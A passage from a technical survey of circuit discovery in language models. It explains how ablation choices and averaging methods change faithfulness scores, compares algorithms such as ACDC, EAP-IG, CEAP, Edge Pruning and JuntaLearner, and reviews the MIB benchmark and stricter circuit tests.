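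One might hope that subtracting the empty circuit's score would correct for such differences. Zhang and colleagues did this, using a separate baseline for each kind of ablation, but the scores still varied widely:

| Circuit | Average values | Resampled values | Learned values |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, 26 heads found by hand | 96% | 64% | 91% |
| IOI, about 260 edges from Edge Pruning | 149% | 100% | 97% |
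| Docstring, 8 heads found by hand | 102% | 77% | 100% |
| Docstring, 129 edges from an automated search | 73% | 92% | 101% |

(The learned values are constants chosen to keep the model's output as close as possible to the original.)

Switching from averages to resampled values lowers the score of the first circuit in the table by about 31 points but raises the last one's by 19. Resampling is therefore not always the harsher test, and no fixed adjustment can correct the scores.

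*Circuit Condensation* (2026) reports an even larger effect. Docstring circuits in two models were originally tested with replacement values from corrupted prompts, and both had an accuracy of zero when the researchers used averages instead. A docstring circuit in a third model still scored 0.92. Circuits that withstood a change of ablation generally kept most of the model's edges, which makes sense because fewer edges then receive replacement values.

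### When the right circuit depends on the ablation

With a trained model, it is hard to know whether a low score reflects a bad circuit or an unsuitable test. Miller and colleagues therefore used models whose workings are known in advance. The tool Tracr builds such models by compiling a short program directly into a transformer's weights, without training. One of them, X-Proportion, reads a string of letters and outputs, at each position, the proportion of letters so far that are "x". For y, x, z, x, w, the right outputs are 0, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 and 2/5.

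The model has two layers with one head each, but the program uses only the first MLP and the second head. An edge also runs directly from the input to that head. The head uses this edge only for the letters' positions, which are the same for every string of a given length.

Researchers can agree on how a model works and still disagree about whether an edge belongs in the circuit, because the answer can depend on how they ablate it. Suppose an edge carries information about the letters in a string and their positions to a head that needs only the positions. Resample ablation replaces the edge's signal with the signal from another string, which changes the letters but not the positions. The head still gets what it needs, so the edge seems unnecessary. Zero ablation replaces the signal with zeros, which removes the positions and makes the model fail, so the edge counts as part of the circuit.

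This had already affected a published comparison. Conmy and colleagues tested three automated search methods on X-Proportion and another compiled model, and found that none fully recovered the "true" circuit. They had defined that circuit by zero ablation, while the searches used resampled values or approximations of them. When Miller and colleagues redefined the true circuit by resample ablation and changed two of the methods to score edges instead of nodes, all three methods recovered it perfectly.

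In trained models too, a circuit can score badly because the search and the test used different replacement values. Mueller and colleagues searched for IOI circuits in GPT-2 small with a fast approximation to edge patching, then tested the circuits with values from corrupted prompts. The area between the faithfulness curve and the 100% line was 0.03 when the search had also used values from corrupted prompts, but 0.29 when it had used averages. Randomly ranked edges gave 0.75.

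Miller and colleagues argue that some choices can be justified. They say researchers should test a circuit made of edges by ablating edges, and if the circuit specifies token positions, the test should distinguish between those positions. The replacement value depends on the question. A researcher who wants to include the mechanism that makes GPT-2 small predict a name should use zero ablation, while one who takes that mechanism as given can use averages over IOI-like prompts.

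### Percentages and averages

Even with the ablation fixed, there are two ways to combine the results from many prompts. A researcher can average the logit differences first and then divide, or calculate a percentage for each prompt and then average the percentages. Suppose there are only two prompts:

| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model's logit difference | 4 | 0.1 | 2.05 |
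| Circuit's logit difference | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Circuit as a percentage of the model | 75% | 1,000% | 538% |

Dividing the averages gives 2 / 2.05, or 98%. Averaging the percentages gives 538%. The results differ because the first method gives more weight to prompts on which the full model has a large logit difference:

(4 / 4.1) × 75% + (0.1 / 4.1) × 1,000% = 98%

The second method weights both prompts equally, so the tiny denominator dominates.

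Wang and colleagues divided the averages. Miller and colleagues got substantially higher scores for the same circuit when they averaged the percentages instead. Both methods remain in use. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* divides averages, while *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a study of models that grade text, calculates a fraction for each prompt and then averages the fractions.

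Both methods also let errors cancel. Suppose the model's logit difference is 2 on each of two prompts, and the circuit's is 4 on one and 0 on the other. The circuit recovers 200% and 0%, so both methods give a score of 100%, although the circuit matches the model on neither prompt. Errors also cancel in the first example's 98%, where the circuit is 1 logit too low on one prompt and 0.9 too high on the other.

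A score that averages the size of each prompt's error prevents this. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) gives one such score, the absolute difference between the model's result and the circuit's, averaged over prompts. In the 200% and 0% case, the average error is 2 logits, as large as the model's average logit difference. In the first example, it is 0.95 logits, nearly half the model's average logit difference of 2.05.

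*Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) also checks whether the circuit produces the same next token as the model, which requires no division. This check reveals some errors that averages hide but, like top-1 accuracy, does not detect changes in the margin.

Cancellation is a real danger for IOI. When Miller and colleagues calculated a percentage for each prompt, the middle half of the results spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few results reached tens of thousands of percent. They concluded that the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts, and they urged researchers to report the worst cases as well as the average.

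### The case for ignoring extreme percentages

In June 2026, Wu, Tonin and Cevher argued in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* that this variation is largely harmless. For one pair of clean and corrupted prompts, let Q be the change in the model's score from the corrupted prompt to the clean one, and Q′ the same change for the circuit. They define unfaithfulness as

U = |1 − Q′ / Q| = |Q′ − Q| / |Q|

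A perfect circuit has U = 0. The numerator, |Q′ − Q|, is the unnormalised gap between the circuit's score and the model's. A gap of 0.02 gives a U of 0.05 when Q is 0.4, but a U of 20 when Q is 0.001.

The variation may arise because researchers usually find one circuit for many prompts, and that circuit suits some better than others. Wu and colleagues tested this by finding a separate circuit for every prompt. They used GPT-2 small and sentences that begin with a plural noun, then "from the", then another plural noun, and scored the model by the probability of plural verbs minus that of singular verbs. With a target of 826 edges, most prompts had low unfaithfulness, but one, sample 78, reached about 20. A poor fit between a shared circuit and individual prompts therefore can't be the main explanation.

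The prompts with the worst unfaithfulness tended to be those with Q close to zero, but the unnormalised gap tended to be larger where |Q| was larger. The worst percentages therefore came mostly from prompts where the circuit's output was relatively close to the model's.

Sample 78 shows how misleading a single prompt can be. A circuit of 31 edges had an unfaithfulness (U) of 0.267, but adding edges raised it to about 80. The underlying score is a difference between two probabilities, so it lies between −1 and 1, and the circuit's score can differ from the model's by at most 2. U divides this gap by |Q|, so |Q| must be 0.025 or less for U to reach 80. The model barely responded to the change from a singular to a plural noun, so even a small mismatch between circuit and model produced a very large U.

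Wu and colleagues suggest that the small circuit may have done so well because it matched the model by coincidence. A circuit that computes something different can still give the same output on one prompt. Adding edges may bring the circuit closer to the model over many prompts while moving it away on that one. They therefore also report a "pessimistic" score, the worst unfaithfulness at a given size or any larger one. This removes coincidental matches, but it makes a small circuit's score depend on how larger circuits behave. The ordinary score showed the same general trends with more noise.

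### Selective contribution scaling

A small Q makes a given gap a large percentage, but that doesn't explain why the gap fails to shrink in proportion when the model responds weakly. Wu and colleagues propose a mechanism they call selective contribution scaling. They score each edge by its estimated contribution to Q and compare the distribution of scores across prompts. When the model responds more strongly, the most important edges contribute much more, while the many minor edges contribute about as much as before.

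Suppose a circuit contains only the most important edges. On one sentence, these edges have a total score of 10 and the minor edges a total of 1, ignoring signs, so the circuit leaves out 1/11 of the total, or 9%. On a sentence with a weaker response, the important edges total 1 and the minor edges still total 1, so the same circuit leaves out half. The omitted share is larger because the behaviour the circuit is supposed to explain is weaker, even though the circuit omits the same amount.

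The evidence is correlational. Prompts with smaller |Q| tend to have scores spread over more edges, so a circuit of fixed size captures a smaller share of the total score, and circuits that capture a smaller share tend to be less faithful. Wu and colleagues tested these correlations on subject–verb agreement, IOI and greater-than in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M, and the general pattern held.

However, many of the correlations were not statistically significant, especially for circuits so accurate that there was little unfaithfulness to explain. On the greater-than task, the unnormalised gap first rose with |Q| and then fell, so the researchers excluded prompts in the upper part of the range when they tested this relationship. Their explanation is therefore better supported for very weak responses, which produce the extreme scores, than for strong ones.

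Wu and colleagues conclude that researchers should calculate faithfulness from averages over all prompts instead of averaging each prompt's percentage, because prompts on which the model barely responds then have little weight. They add that most search methods average each edge's score over all prompts, so the resulting circuit should likewise be judged on the model's combined behaviour across them.

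Dividing averages does not help when the denominator is small for the whole dataset. Rai and colleagues had this problem with Qwen2.5-7B on prompts about which object is in a box of a given colour, where the empty circuit scored almost as high as the full model. The circuit found on these prompts scored 57%, while one found on a different version of the task scored 249%. Scores from two random resamples of the same test prompts could differ by about 122 percentage points, compared with a median of 5.6 for the other datasets, so Rai and colleagues excluded the comparison.

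### Which worries remain

Near-zero denominators are a convincing explanation for Miller and colleagues' most extreme results. If the IOI circuit gives a logit difference of 3, the full model's must be only 0.03 for the score to reach 10,000%. Such prompts should exist, because GPT-2 small gives the wrong name the higher logit on 0.7% of IOI prompts, and on some others its logit difference must be just above zero. When the wrong name has the higher logit in the full model, a correct circuit gets a negative score. For example, logit differences of −1 for the model and 2 for the circuit give −200%.

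The explanation works less well for ordinary prompts. The spread of up to 50 points covers the middle half of the results, so a few extreme values can't account for it. On a prompt with the model's average logit difference of 3.56, 50 points is about 1.8 logits, or a factor of six in the relative probability of the two names. Wu and colleagues did not retest the 26-head circuit, so it is unclear how much of this spread is harmless. Their preferred average would not show this either, because errors in opposite directions still cancel.

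In logit difference recovered, the denominator comes from the intact model, so it is the same whether the researcher ablates nodes or edges, or uses averages or resampled values. Only the circuit's output changes, so small denominators do not explain why the score depends on the ablation. The advantage of BABA prompts also appeared whichever way Miller and colleagues averaged, so it is not simply a result of averaging percentages with tiny denominators.

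## Automated circuit discovery

Wang and colleagues needed many rounds of path patching and a lot of judgement to find 26 attention heads in a small model. Circuit discovery algorithms automate this search, but a researcher still has to define the task and interpret the components that the search finds.

### ACDC: pruning one edge at a time

The algorithm of Conmy and colleagues, Automatic Circuit DisCovery (ACDC), starts with the whole graph and removes edges, working backwards from the output. The researcher supplies clean prompts, a corrupted partner for each, and a threshold τ. For any subgraph H, let D(H) be the KL divergence between the full model's output and the output when every edge outside H carries its corrupted value, averaged over the prompts. The loop is:

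1. Set H to the full graph, so that D(H) = 0.
2. Take the next component, going from the output towards the input.
3. For each edge into that component, compute D for H without the edge.
4. If D rises by less than τ, remove the edge for good. Otherwise keep it.
5. When no components remain, return H.

Suppose the output reads from heads A, B and C, in layers 1, 2 and 3. A and B both copy the right name, and either is enough, while C does very little. ACDC tests edges from later layers first. With τ = 0.1, the run might go like this:

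| Edge tested | D before | D after | Rise | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C to output | 0 | 0.02 | 0.02 | remove |
| B to output | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.03 | remove |
| A to output | 0.05 | 1.25 | 1.20 | keep |

The circuit is A alone. If the loop had tested A before B, it would have kept B instead. With a threshold of 0.025, it would have kept both. Testing order changed the result in one of Conmy and colleagues' experiments. The threshold also limits only the damage from each removal, so many small losses can add up.

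For the greater-than task, ACDC kept 68 of GPT-2 small's roughly 32,000 edges. These edges covered all five types of component in the known circuit, and researchers had already found all of them by hand. For IOI, ACDC missed the negative name movers when it used logit difference as its metric, because removing one of these heads raises the logit difference. With KL divergence, it found them only at very low thresholds.

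The best settings also varied between tasks. A task-specific score worked well on the docstring task, but logit difference made the IOI results worse. Conmy and colleagues judged the results against circuits found by hand, and warn that these probably contain unneeded edges and lack some important ones.

ACDC's main drawback is cost, because it runs the model once for every edge. CodeLlama-13B, a model for writing code, has 3.88 million edges.

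### Estimating every edge at once

Edge attribution patching (EAP), from *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023), replaces these separate runs with one calculation. Let component u have the output aᵤ on the clean prompt and a′ᵤ on the corrupted one, and let xᵥ be the input of a later component v. Since xᵥ is a sum of earlier outputs, corrupting the edge from u to v changes it by a′ᵤ − aᵤ. If m is the score, a first-order approximation gives

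m(patched) ≈ m(clean) + (a′ᵤ − aᵤ) · ∂m/∂xᵥ

The estimated drop in score is therefore

EAP(u → v) = (aᵤ − a′ᵤ) · ∂m/∂xᵥ

or the change in activation times the gradient. If an edge carries a single number that falls from 2 to 0.5, and the score has a slope of 3, the estimate is 1.5 × 3 = 4.5. Backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients when training a network, yields the gradient for every component in one backward pass. Two forward passes and one backward pass thus cover every edge.

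The researcher then builds a circuit from the highest-scoring edges. Mueller and colleagues note that taking the top n edges can produce a circuit with no complete path from input to output. A greedy search avoids this by starting at the logits and repeatedly adding the highest-scoring edge that leads into a component already in the circuit.

In the 2023 study, EAP's estimates agreed only weakly with the results of real patching (R² = 0.27) and tended to be about twice as large. For the most extreme edge, the score rose quickly at first as the researchers blended in the corrupted value, then levelled off, so extrapolating from the initial slope overstated the effect.

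A flat gradient causes the opposite error. Suppose the metric rises one for one with an edge's activation until the activation reaches 3, then stays constant. If the activation is 4 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, patching lowers the metric by 3. But the gradient at 4 is zero, so EAP gives the edge a score of 0. If the metric is KL divergence from the clean output, EAP gives every edge a score of 0, because the divergence is at its minimum on the clean run and its gradient there is zero.

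Hanna and colleagues' remedy, EAP-IG (for "integrated gradients"), averages the gradient over several points between the two prompts. Let x₀ be the corrupted prompt's embeddings and x_K the clean prompt's, with evenly spaced blends in between. At blend k, the edge has activation aₖ and the score has gradient gₖ with respect to it. Then

EAP-IG = (a_K − a₀) · (1/K) Σ gₖ

with k running from 0 to K − 1. This version, called EAP-IG-inputs, blends only the embeddings and lets the model compute everything else. Another, EAP-IG-activations, blends the activations themselves one layer at a time, which multiplies the cost by the number of layers. A third variant, EAP-GP, replaces the straight line between the prompts with a path that follows the model's own gradients. Seth and colleagues put its cost at about twice that of EAP-IG.

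In June 2026, *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* proposed a change to the weights in this average. Conductance-based EAP (CEAP) uses

CEAP = Σ gₖ · (aₖ₊₁ − aₖ)

EAP-IG weights every gradient equally, as if the activation moved by the same amount at every step, whereas CEAP weights each gradient by how far the activation actually moved.

In the example above, suppose the activation rises from 0 to 3 over the first half of the path and from 3 to 4 over the second half. With K = 2, the gradients are 1 and 0:

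| Method | Calculation | Estimated drop |
|---|---|---|
| EAP | (4 − 0) × 0 | 0 |
| EAP-IG | (4 − 0) × (1 + 0) / 2 | 2 |
| CEAP | 1 × 3 + 0 × 1 | 3 |
| Real patching | | 3 |

More steps do not help EAP-IG here, because the gradient is 1 along exactly half of the path however many steps it takes. If another edge steadily contributed 2.5, EAP-IG would wrongly rank it above this one.

Wu and colleagues prove that CEAP avoids such mistakes when the score is a sum of separate branches. This holds because, if a branch contributes f(a), summing its gradient times each small change in a gives the total change in f, which is exactly what patching that branch would measure. The proof does not cover branches that interact, such as a head and its backup.

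They also tested how much the circuit changes with a new sample of prompts. From about 10,000 prompts for each task, they drew four sets of 1,000, found a circuit for each set, and computed the Jaccard overlap of every pair. Across four models and three tasks, with each template handled separately, CEAP's circuits overlapped at least as much as EAP-IG's and were about as faithful, for the same amount of compute.

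### Learning which edges to keep

The EAP family scores each edge without checking how the chosen edges work together. Edge Pruning, from Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, instead treats the whole choice as an optimisation problem. Each edge from component j to component i gets a mask zⱼᵢ between 0 and 1, and the input to i becomes

xᵢ = Σⱼ [zⱼᵢ yⱼ + (1 − zⱼᵢ) ỹⱼ]

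where yⱼ is the output of j in the masked model and ỹⱼ is its output on the corrupted prompt. A mask of 1 keeps the edge, and a mask of 0 patches it. The model's own weights stay fixed while gradient descent adjusts the masks to reduce

loss = KL(full model ‖ masked model) + sparsity penalty

During training, the penalty pushes the share of removed edges towards a rising target. Each mask is a random number drawn from a range slightly wider than 0 to 1 and then clipped, so many masks land on exactly 0 or 1. After training, the researcher rounds each mask to 0 or 1, typically with a cutoff of 0.5. A second set of masks can switch off whole components, which speeds up the removal of edges.

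The method needs a lot of memory because each component receives its own mixture of earlier outputs, so the program must store those outputs separately. But it handles large datasets and large models. On IOI prompts from 30 templates, the next-best method needed 2.65 times as many edges to find circuits of the same faithfulness. In CodeLlama-13B, Bhaskar and colleagues found circuits for evaluating logical expressions that matched the full model's performance with about 0.04% of its edges, or roughly 1,600.

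In *Functional Faithfulness in the Wild*, Yu, Niu and colleagues (2024) change the loss so that the search looks for circuits that are necessary as well as sufficient. One term rewards the circuit for giving the model's own answer, and another pushes the rest of the model towards random guessing once the circuit is removed. They learn masks for individual weights as well as edges, and replace whatever they remove with zeros.

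Edge Pruning needs a new training run for each circuit size. In September 2026, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, removed this requirement. Their method gives each unit a score sᵢ and, at every training step, draws a random size k. The masks are

αᵢ = σ(sᵢ + c)

where σ is a smooth function that rises from 0 to 1, and c is the number that makes the masks add up to k. The method then runs the masked model and adjusts the scores to improve its answers. No sparsity penalty is necessary because k already fixes the size. Since a larger k raises every mask, the result is a single ranking that contains nested circuits of every size, like Russian dolls.

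### Tracing attention without patching

*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, February 2026) introduced ACC++, which needs only one forward pass on one prompt, without a corrupted version of the prompt. The method identifies why each head attends where it does.

Before softmax, the attention score between the current position d and an earlier position s is x_d Ω x_s, where x_d and x_s are the residual streams there and Ω is a fixed matrix that combines the head's query and key weights. A standard technique called singular value decomposition splits Ω into pairs of directions uₖ and vₖ, each with a strength σₖ:

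attention score = Σₖ σₖ (x_d · uₖ)(vₖ · x_s)

Since x_d is the sum of earlier components' outputs, the score splits further into one term for each pair of component and direction. If component i wrote oᵢ at position d, its term for direction k is σₖ (oᵢ · uₖ)(vₖ · x_s). Each term is a candidate "signal".

ACC++ starts from the components that directly raise the logit of the answer. It uses integrated gradients to rank the signals by their effect on the attention weight after softmax, which also reflects competition from other positions. It then removes them in that order until the weight falls below a threshold τ. For example, if the weight is 0.8, and removing the first signal lowers it to 0.5 and removing the second lowers it to 0.1, a threshold of 0.2 would put both signals in the graph. The method does the same for position s, and then repeats the analysis for the heads that sent the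 signals.

The graphs are much smaller than those produced by the earlier version, ACC. For IOI, the average number of edges per prompt fell from 639 to 154 in GPT-2 small and from 7,086 to 215 in Gemma 2 2B. The circuits also overlap heavily with those found by patching.

But Franco and colleagues choose signals by their effect on attention rather than on the model's answer. A signal could determine where a head attends even if what the head copies from there has no effect on the answer. As a partial check, they removed some of the signals during IOI runs, which often changed the model's performance measurably.

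### Searching for sets of heads

Backup heads remain a problem for any method that scores heads separately. *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with the IOI circuit, where the name movers score 0.14 under ordinary noising and their backups score 0.74, so the backups look more important.

One way to account for backup heads comes from the philosophy of causation. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first. Billy's rock would have broken the bottle if Suzy had not thrown, but her throw makes a difference if we hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock never hit. The equivalent in a model is to hold some later heads, called witnesses, at their clean outputs so that they cannot compensate for the head being tested. The name movers score 1.16 and the backups 0.60, averaged over different choices of witnesses.

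Testing every set of heads and witnesses is impossible, so their algorithm, JuntaLearner (October 2026), learns which sets to test:

1. Give every head a trainable number, initially zero.
2. Add random noise to these numbers and select the k heads with the highest totals.
3. Choose a fixed share of the later heads as witnesses and hold them at their clean outputs.
4. Corrupt all k heads together and measure the drop in logit difference.
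5. Use gradients to raise the numbers of heads whose selection increases the drop.
6. Repeat with new sets, reducing k in stages.

The final ranking comes from the gradients recorded during training. Large sets of heads reveal effects that appear only when several heads fail together, and smaller sets then help to distinguish the individual heads.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested the method on five tasks in each of three models. Besides faithfulness, they measured "kill", the share of the behaviour lost when the circuit is corrupted, and "net", which is kill minus the average damage to other tasks. The table gives averages that favour small circuits and give no credit for exceeding 100%:

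| Ranking | Faithfulness | Kill | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| JuntaLearner, best settings for each task and measure | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| JuntaLearner, one setting per model | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.48 |
| Exact noising of single heads | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| Matryoshka Attribution | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.36 |
| EAP | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.45 |
| EAP-IG | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.29 |

(The rankings from noising, EAP and EAP-IG put the most helpful heads first.)

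With one setting per model, JuntaLearner hardly beats exact noising of single heads. The top row has a larger lead, but the researchers picked its settings using the same scores the table reports, which favours it. The witnesses also helped less than the IOI example suggests. Holding all eligible later heads fixed lowered all three scores in GPT-2 small and Llama 3.1 8B. In Qwen3-1.7B, it raised the net score but lowered the other two. Most of the measurable benefit came from starting with large sets.

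JuntaLearner's clearer advantage is speed in large models. The compute it needs does not grow with the number of heads. In Llama 3.1 8B, it took 14 to 16 minutes on the slowest task, while exact noising took 97. It was slower than exact noising in the two smaller models.

### Choices left to the user

All these methods leave important decisions to the researcher:

| Method | Score | Replacement values | What sets the circuit's size | Other choices |
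|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | KL divergence or a task score | corrupted prompt or zero | threshold on the rise in D | order of testing |
| EAP | any score with a useful gradient on the clean run | corrupted prompt or average | number of edges | rank by signed or absolute score |
| EAP-IG, CEAP | any score with a gradient | usually corrupted prompt | number of edges | as for EAP, plus number of steps |
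| Edge Pruning | KL divergence, in the published version | corrupted prompt | target sparsity and rounding point | training settings |
| Matryoshka Attribution | any loss with a gradient | corrupted prompt | number of units, chosen afterwards | which sizes to train on |
| ACC++ | the answer whose logit to trace | none | threshold on attention | few |
| JuntaLearner | drop from noising, gain from denoising, or both | corrupted prompt | number of heads, chosen afterwards | set sizes and share of witnesses |

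For data without natural pairs, Seth and colleagues' software library includes two further methods that use only clean prompts. One learns masks with a penalty on the information they let through. The other splits every activation into a relevant and an irrelevant part and tracks both parts through the layers.

### A benchmark with two scores

Mueller and colleagues built the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) to compare methods on equal terms. It covers IOI, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions and school science questions, in models from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers use the same corrupted prompts for every method and keep one test set private.

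The benchmark's two scores, the areas under and around the faithfulness curve described earlier, are called the circuit performance ratio (CPR) and the circuit–model distance (CMD). If f(k) is the faithfulness of the circuit that contains a share k of the model's edges, then

CPR = ∫ f(k) dk

CMD = ∫ |1 − f(k)| dk

both taken from k = 0 to 1. Circuits that match the model at every size get a CPR of 1 and a CMD of 0, while circuits that reach 200% at every size get a better CPR, 2, but a worse CMD, 1.

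How far a circuit overshoots depends on when it takes in the components that work against the right answer. Suppose four components add 4, −3, 2 and 1 to the logit difference, so the model's total is 4. The circuit can grow by adding the most helpful component first, or the one with the largest effect in either direction:

| Order | Faithfulness with 1, 2, 3 and 4 components | Average faithfulness | Average distance from 100% |
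|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 2, 1, −3 | 100%, 150%, 175%, 100% | 131% | 31% |
| 4, −3, 2, 1 | 100%, 25%, 75%, 100% | 75% | 25% |

CPR is better when the harmful component is added later, while CMD is slightly better when it is added earlier. Mueller and colleagues therefore rank edges by signed score for CPR and by absolute score for CMD.

According to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), CPR may suit a search for components that improve the model's performance, while CMD may suit a search for the full algorithm. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) objects that CMD penalises methods for correctly finding harmful components. The example shows how this can happen. The second order correctly includes the component worth −3 early, and its faithfulness drops to 25% until enough helpful components are added to offset that component.

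Some of the benchmark's results are below. They come from the tests small enough for every method to finish:

| Method | IOI, GPT-2 small: CMD / CPR | IOI, Qwen2.5-0.5B: CMD / CPR | Multiple choice, Qwen2.5-0.5B: CMD / CPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.75 / 0.25 | 0.72 / 0.28 | 0.73 / 0.27 |
| Exact patching of each edge | 0.02 / 2.30 | 0.49 / 1.21 | 0.36 / 0.85 |
| EAP | 0.03 / 1.20 | 0.15 / 0.26 | 0.07 / 0.85 |
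| EAP-IG-inputs | 0.03 / 1.85 | 0.02 / 1.63 | 0.08 / 1.16 |
| Learned mask (UGS) | 0.03 / 0.97 | 0.03 / 0.98 | 0.20 / 1.17 |

EAP-IG-inputs did best on average on both scores. It often beat exact patching, even though it only approximates that method. Mueller and colleagues suggest two reasons: they ran exact patching on fewer examples because it is slow, and the effects of single edges do not reliably predict the effect of removing many together.

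### The newest results

In January 2026, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* reported that RelP, a gradient method with modified backpropagation rules, had the best CMD on three of five Llama 3.1 tasks and the second best on the other two. The comparison used the benchmark's original results for the other methods.

Matryoshka Attribution then took first place on the CPR leaderboard in September, with an average of 5.6 against 1.95 for the runner-up. Circuits that match the model score 1, so the method's circuits, averaged over circuit sizes, favour the right answer more than five times as strongly as the model does, relative to the empty circuit. Their CMD, which is the average distance from 1, must therefore be poor. It cannot be smaller than the distance of the average from 1, so it would be about 4.6 or more, compared with about 0.7 for random rankings.

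The overshoot occurs because Arora and colleagues train the scores to maximize the logit difference. They acknowledge that CPR has no upper limit and gives most weight to large circuits. Across the benchmark's ten circuit sizes, 80% of the score comes from circuits with at least a fifth of the model's edges. Even a random ranking gets a CPR of 0.25, because faithfulness climbs from about 0 to 1 as the circuit grows from half the model to all of it.

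They therefore propose a further score, compactness, which measures how often the circuit prefers the right answer to the wrong one and gives more weight to small circuits. It cannot exceed 1. By this measure, their method scores higher than integrated gradients or slightly lower, depending on the units.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues confirmed the overshoot in October, using circuits of whole components on the benchmark's public test set. They summed 1 − CMD over twelve model-task combinations, so a perfect total would be 12. JuntaLearner scored 9.1 and Matryoshka Attribution 1.0. However, Matryoshka Attribution's circuits became faithful at smaller sizes and did better on a faithfulness score that ignores overshoot and favours small circuits. JuntaLearner's total corresponds to an average CMD of 0.24. EAP-IG-inputs averaged about 0.07 in the original benchmark, but that was with circuits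 of edges, which can be much sparser than circuits of whole components.

### How good is EAP-IG?

A method that scores well on average across a benchmark can still find poor small circuits. Bayat Makou and colleagues studied a copying task in which the model reads a sequence such as "A B C D", then "A B C" again, and must continue with "D". When they limited EAP-IG to circuits as small as ACDC's, its circuits recovered only 2–15% of base accuracy.

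The two findings are compatible. Mueller and colleagues did not include ACDC in their comparison, so the benchmark never ranked EAP-IG above it. Its scores also depend mostly on large circuits, whereas the copying study compared the methods at the sizes ACDC reached. Finally, the benchmark uses logit difference, which can stay high even when a third token has a higher logit than the right answer.

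ACDC tests each edge in the graph that remains after earlier removals, so it can detect that an edge has become essential. EAP-IG scores all edges once, in the full graph, and doesn't update the scores as the circuit shrinks. This difference should matter most for small circuits, so a researcher who uses EAP-IG to find one should test it at its actual size and measure accuracy as well as logit difference.

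## Stricter tests of a circuit

Because a faithfulness score compares averages, it can hide disagreements on particular prompts. A circuit that produced a logit difference of 3.4 on every IOI prompt would recover 96% of GPT-2 small's average of 3.56, yet it would give the recipient's name a higher logit even on prompts where the model gives the giver's name a higher one. Researchers have proposed several tests that measure more than the average.

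### Three earlier tests

*Causal Scrubbing* (2022), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes a test for complete explanations. The researcher has to state what each component computes and which earlier components it relies on. The test then replaces every activation that could change without affecting the result, according to the explanation.

Suppose a network takes three numbers as input. The hypothesis is that component A computes whether the first number is above 3, B computes whether the second is, and D computes whether at least one of them is. The third number and component C don't matter. The first number is above 3 in both (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4), so if the hypothesis is right, A's activation on one input can replace its activation on the other. C's activation can come from any input. Causal scrubbing makes all such replacements at once, working back from the output,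 and measures how much of the model's performance remains.

The more specific an explanation is, the more replacements it allows. For a small model that checks whether parentheses balance, explanations that covered part of the mechanism in detail preserved 84% and 88% of performance, while the full explanation preserved 72%. For induction in a two-layer model, the textbook account preserved only 35%, but adding several more routes for information raised this to 86%. Buck Shlegeris, a co-author, later called the team's results for IOI mediocre and said the negative results had led the team to abandon interpretability research.

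A high score doesn't prove that an explanation is right. The test can't distinguish two features that always occur together in the data. Its score, like a faithfulness score, can also be too high when the explanation leaves out components such as IOI's negative name movers.

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* turns three requirements into statistical tests that a circuit passes or fails:

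- **Equivalence:** on a random prompt, the circuit and the model should be about equally likely to get the higher score. With the tolerance the researchers chose, the circuit must outscore the model on 40–60% of prompts.
- **Independence:** once the researcher removes the circuit, the score of what remains should have no statistical relation to the intact model's score.
- **Minimality:** removing any edge should matter more than removing an irrelevant one. For comparison, the researchers add random paths to the circuit and measure the effect of removing an edge from those.

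| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two models compiled from programs | pass | pass | pass |
| Induction | fail | pass | pass |
| Docstring | fail | fail | pass |
| IOI | fail | fail | fail |
| Greater-than | fail | fail | fail |

The researchers could remove about half of the greater-than circuit's edges and a fifth of the IOI circuit's with little effect on faithfulness. But the circuits are far from arbitrary, since both were more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges.

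Equivalence is also a weaker requirement than its name suggests. A circuit whose logit difference is 1 too high on half the prompts and 1 too low on the rest would pass, although it never matches the model, while a circuit that is always 0.01 too high would fail. Passing the equivalence or independence test means only that the researchers found no significant violation, and they did not study how often these tests miss a real violation.

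In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024), uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso looked for the inputs on which a circuit does worst. They sampled a million pairs of clean and corrupted prompts, measured the KL divergence between the circuit's output and the model's, and reported the highest values along with the average. For the IOI and docstring circuits, the worst cases were more than five standard deviations above the mean. The largest of a million draws from a normal distribution would be almost as far out, so this figure alone is not alarming. But the standard deviations were large, so the circuits' accuracy varied a lot between prompts.

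The greater-than circuit held up best, even though it failed all three statistical tests. Its extra edges count against it in a minimality test, but they do not necessarily make its output less like the model's.

### Reproducing the model's mistakes

In September 2026, Zhang and colleagues proposed a more direct check. They divide the prompts into those the full model gets right and those it gets wrong, and count how often the circuit gives the model's answer in each group. To match the model on an error, the circuit has to give the same wrong answer.

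For IOI, only the logits of the two names are compared, and the model is wrong when the incorrect name has the higher logit. GPT-2 small was wrong on 884 of 100,000 test prompts, similar to the 0.7% that Wang and colleagues had measured. Errors this rare hardly affect an average over all prompts. When everything outside the hand-found circuit was replaced with average values, the circuit agreed with the model on nearly 99% of all prompts but reproduced only 15.2% of its errors.

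| IOI circuit | Faithfulness | Agreement when the model is right | Agreement when the model is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 heads found by hand | 96% | 99.5% | 15.2% |
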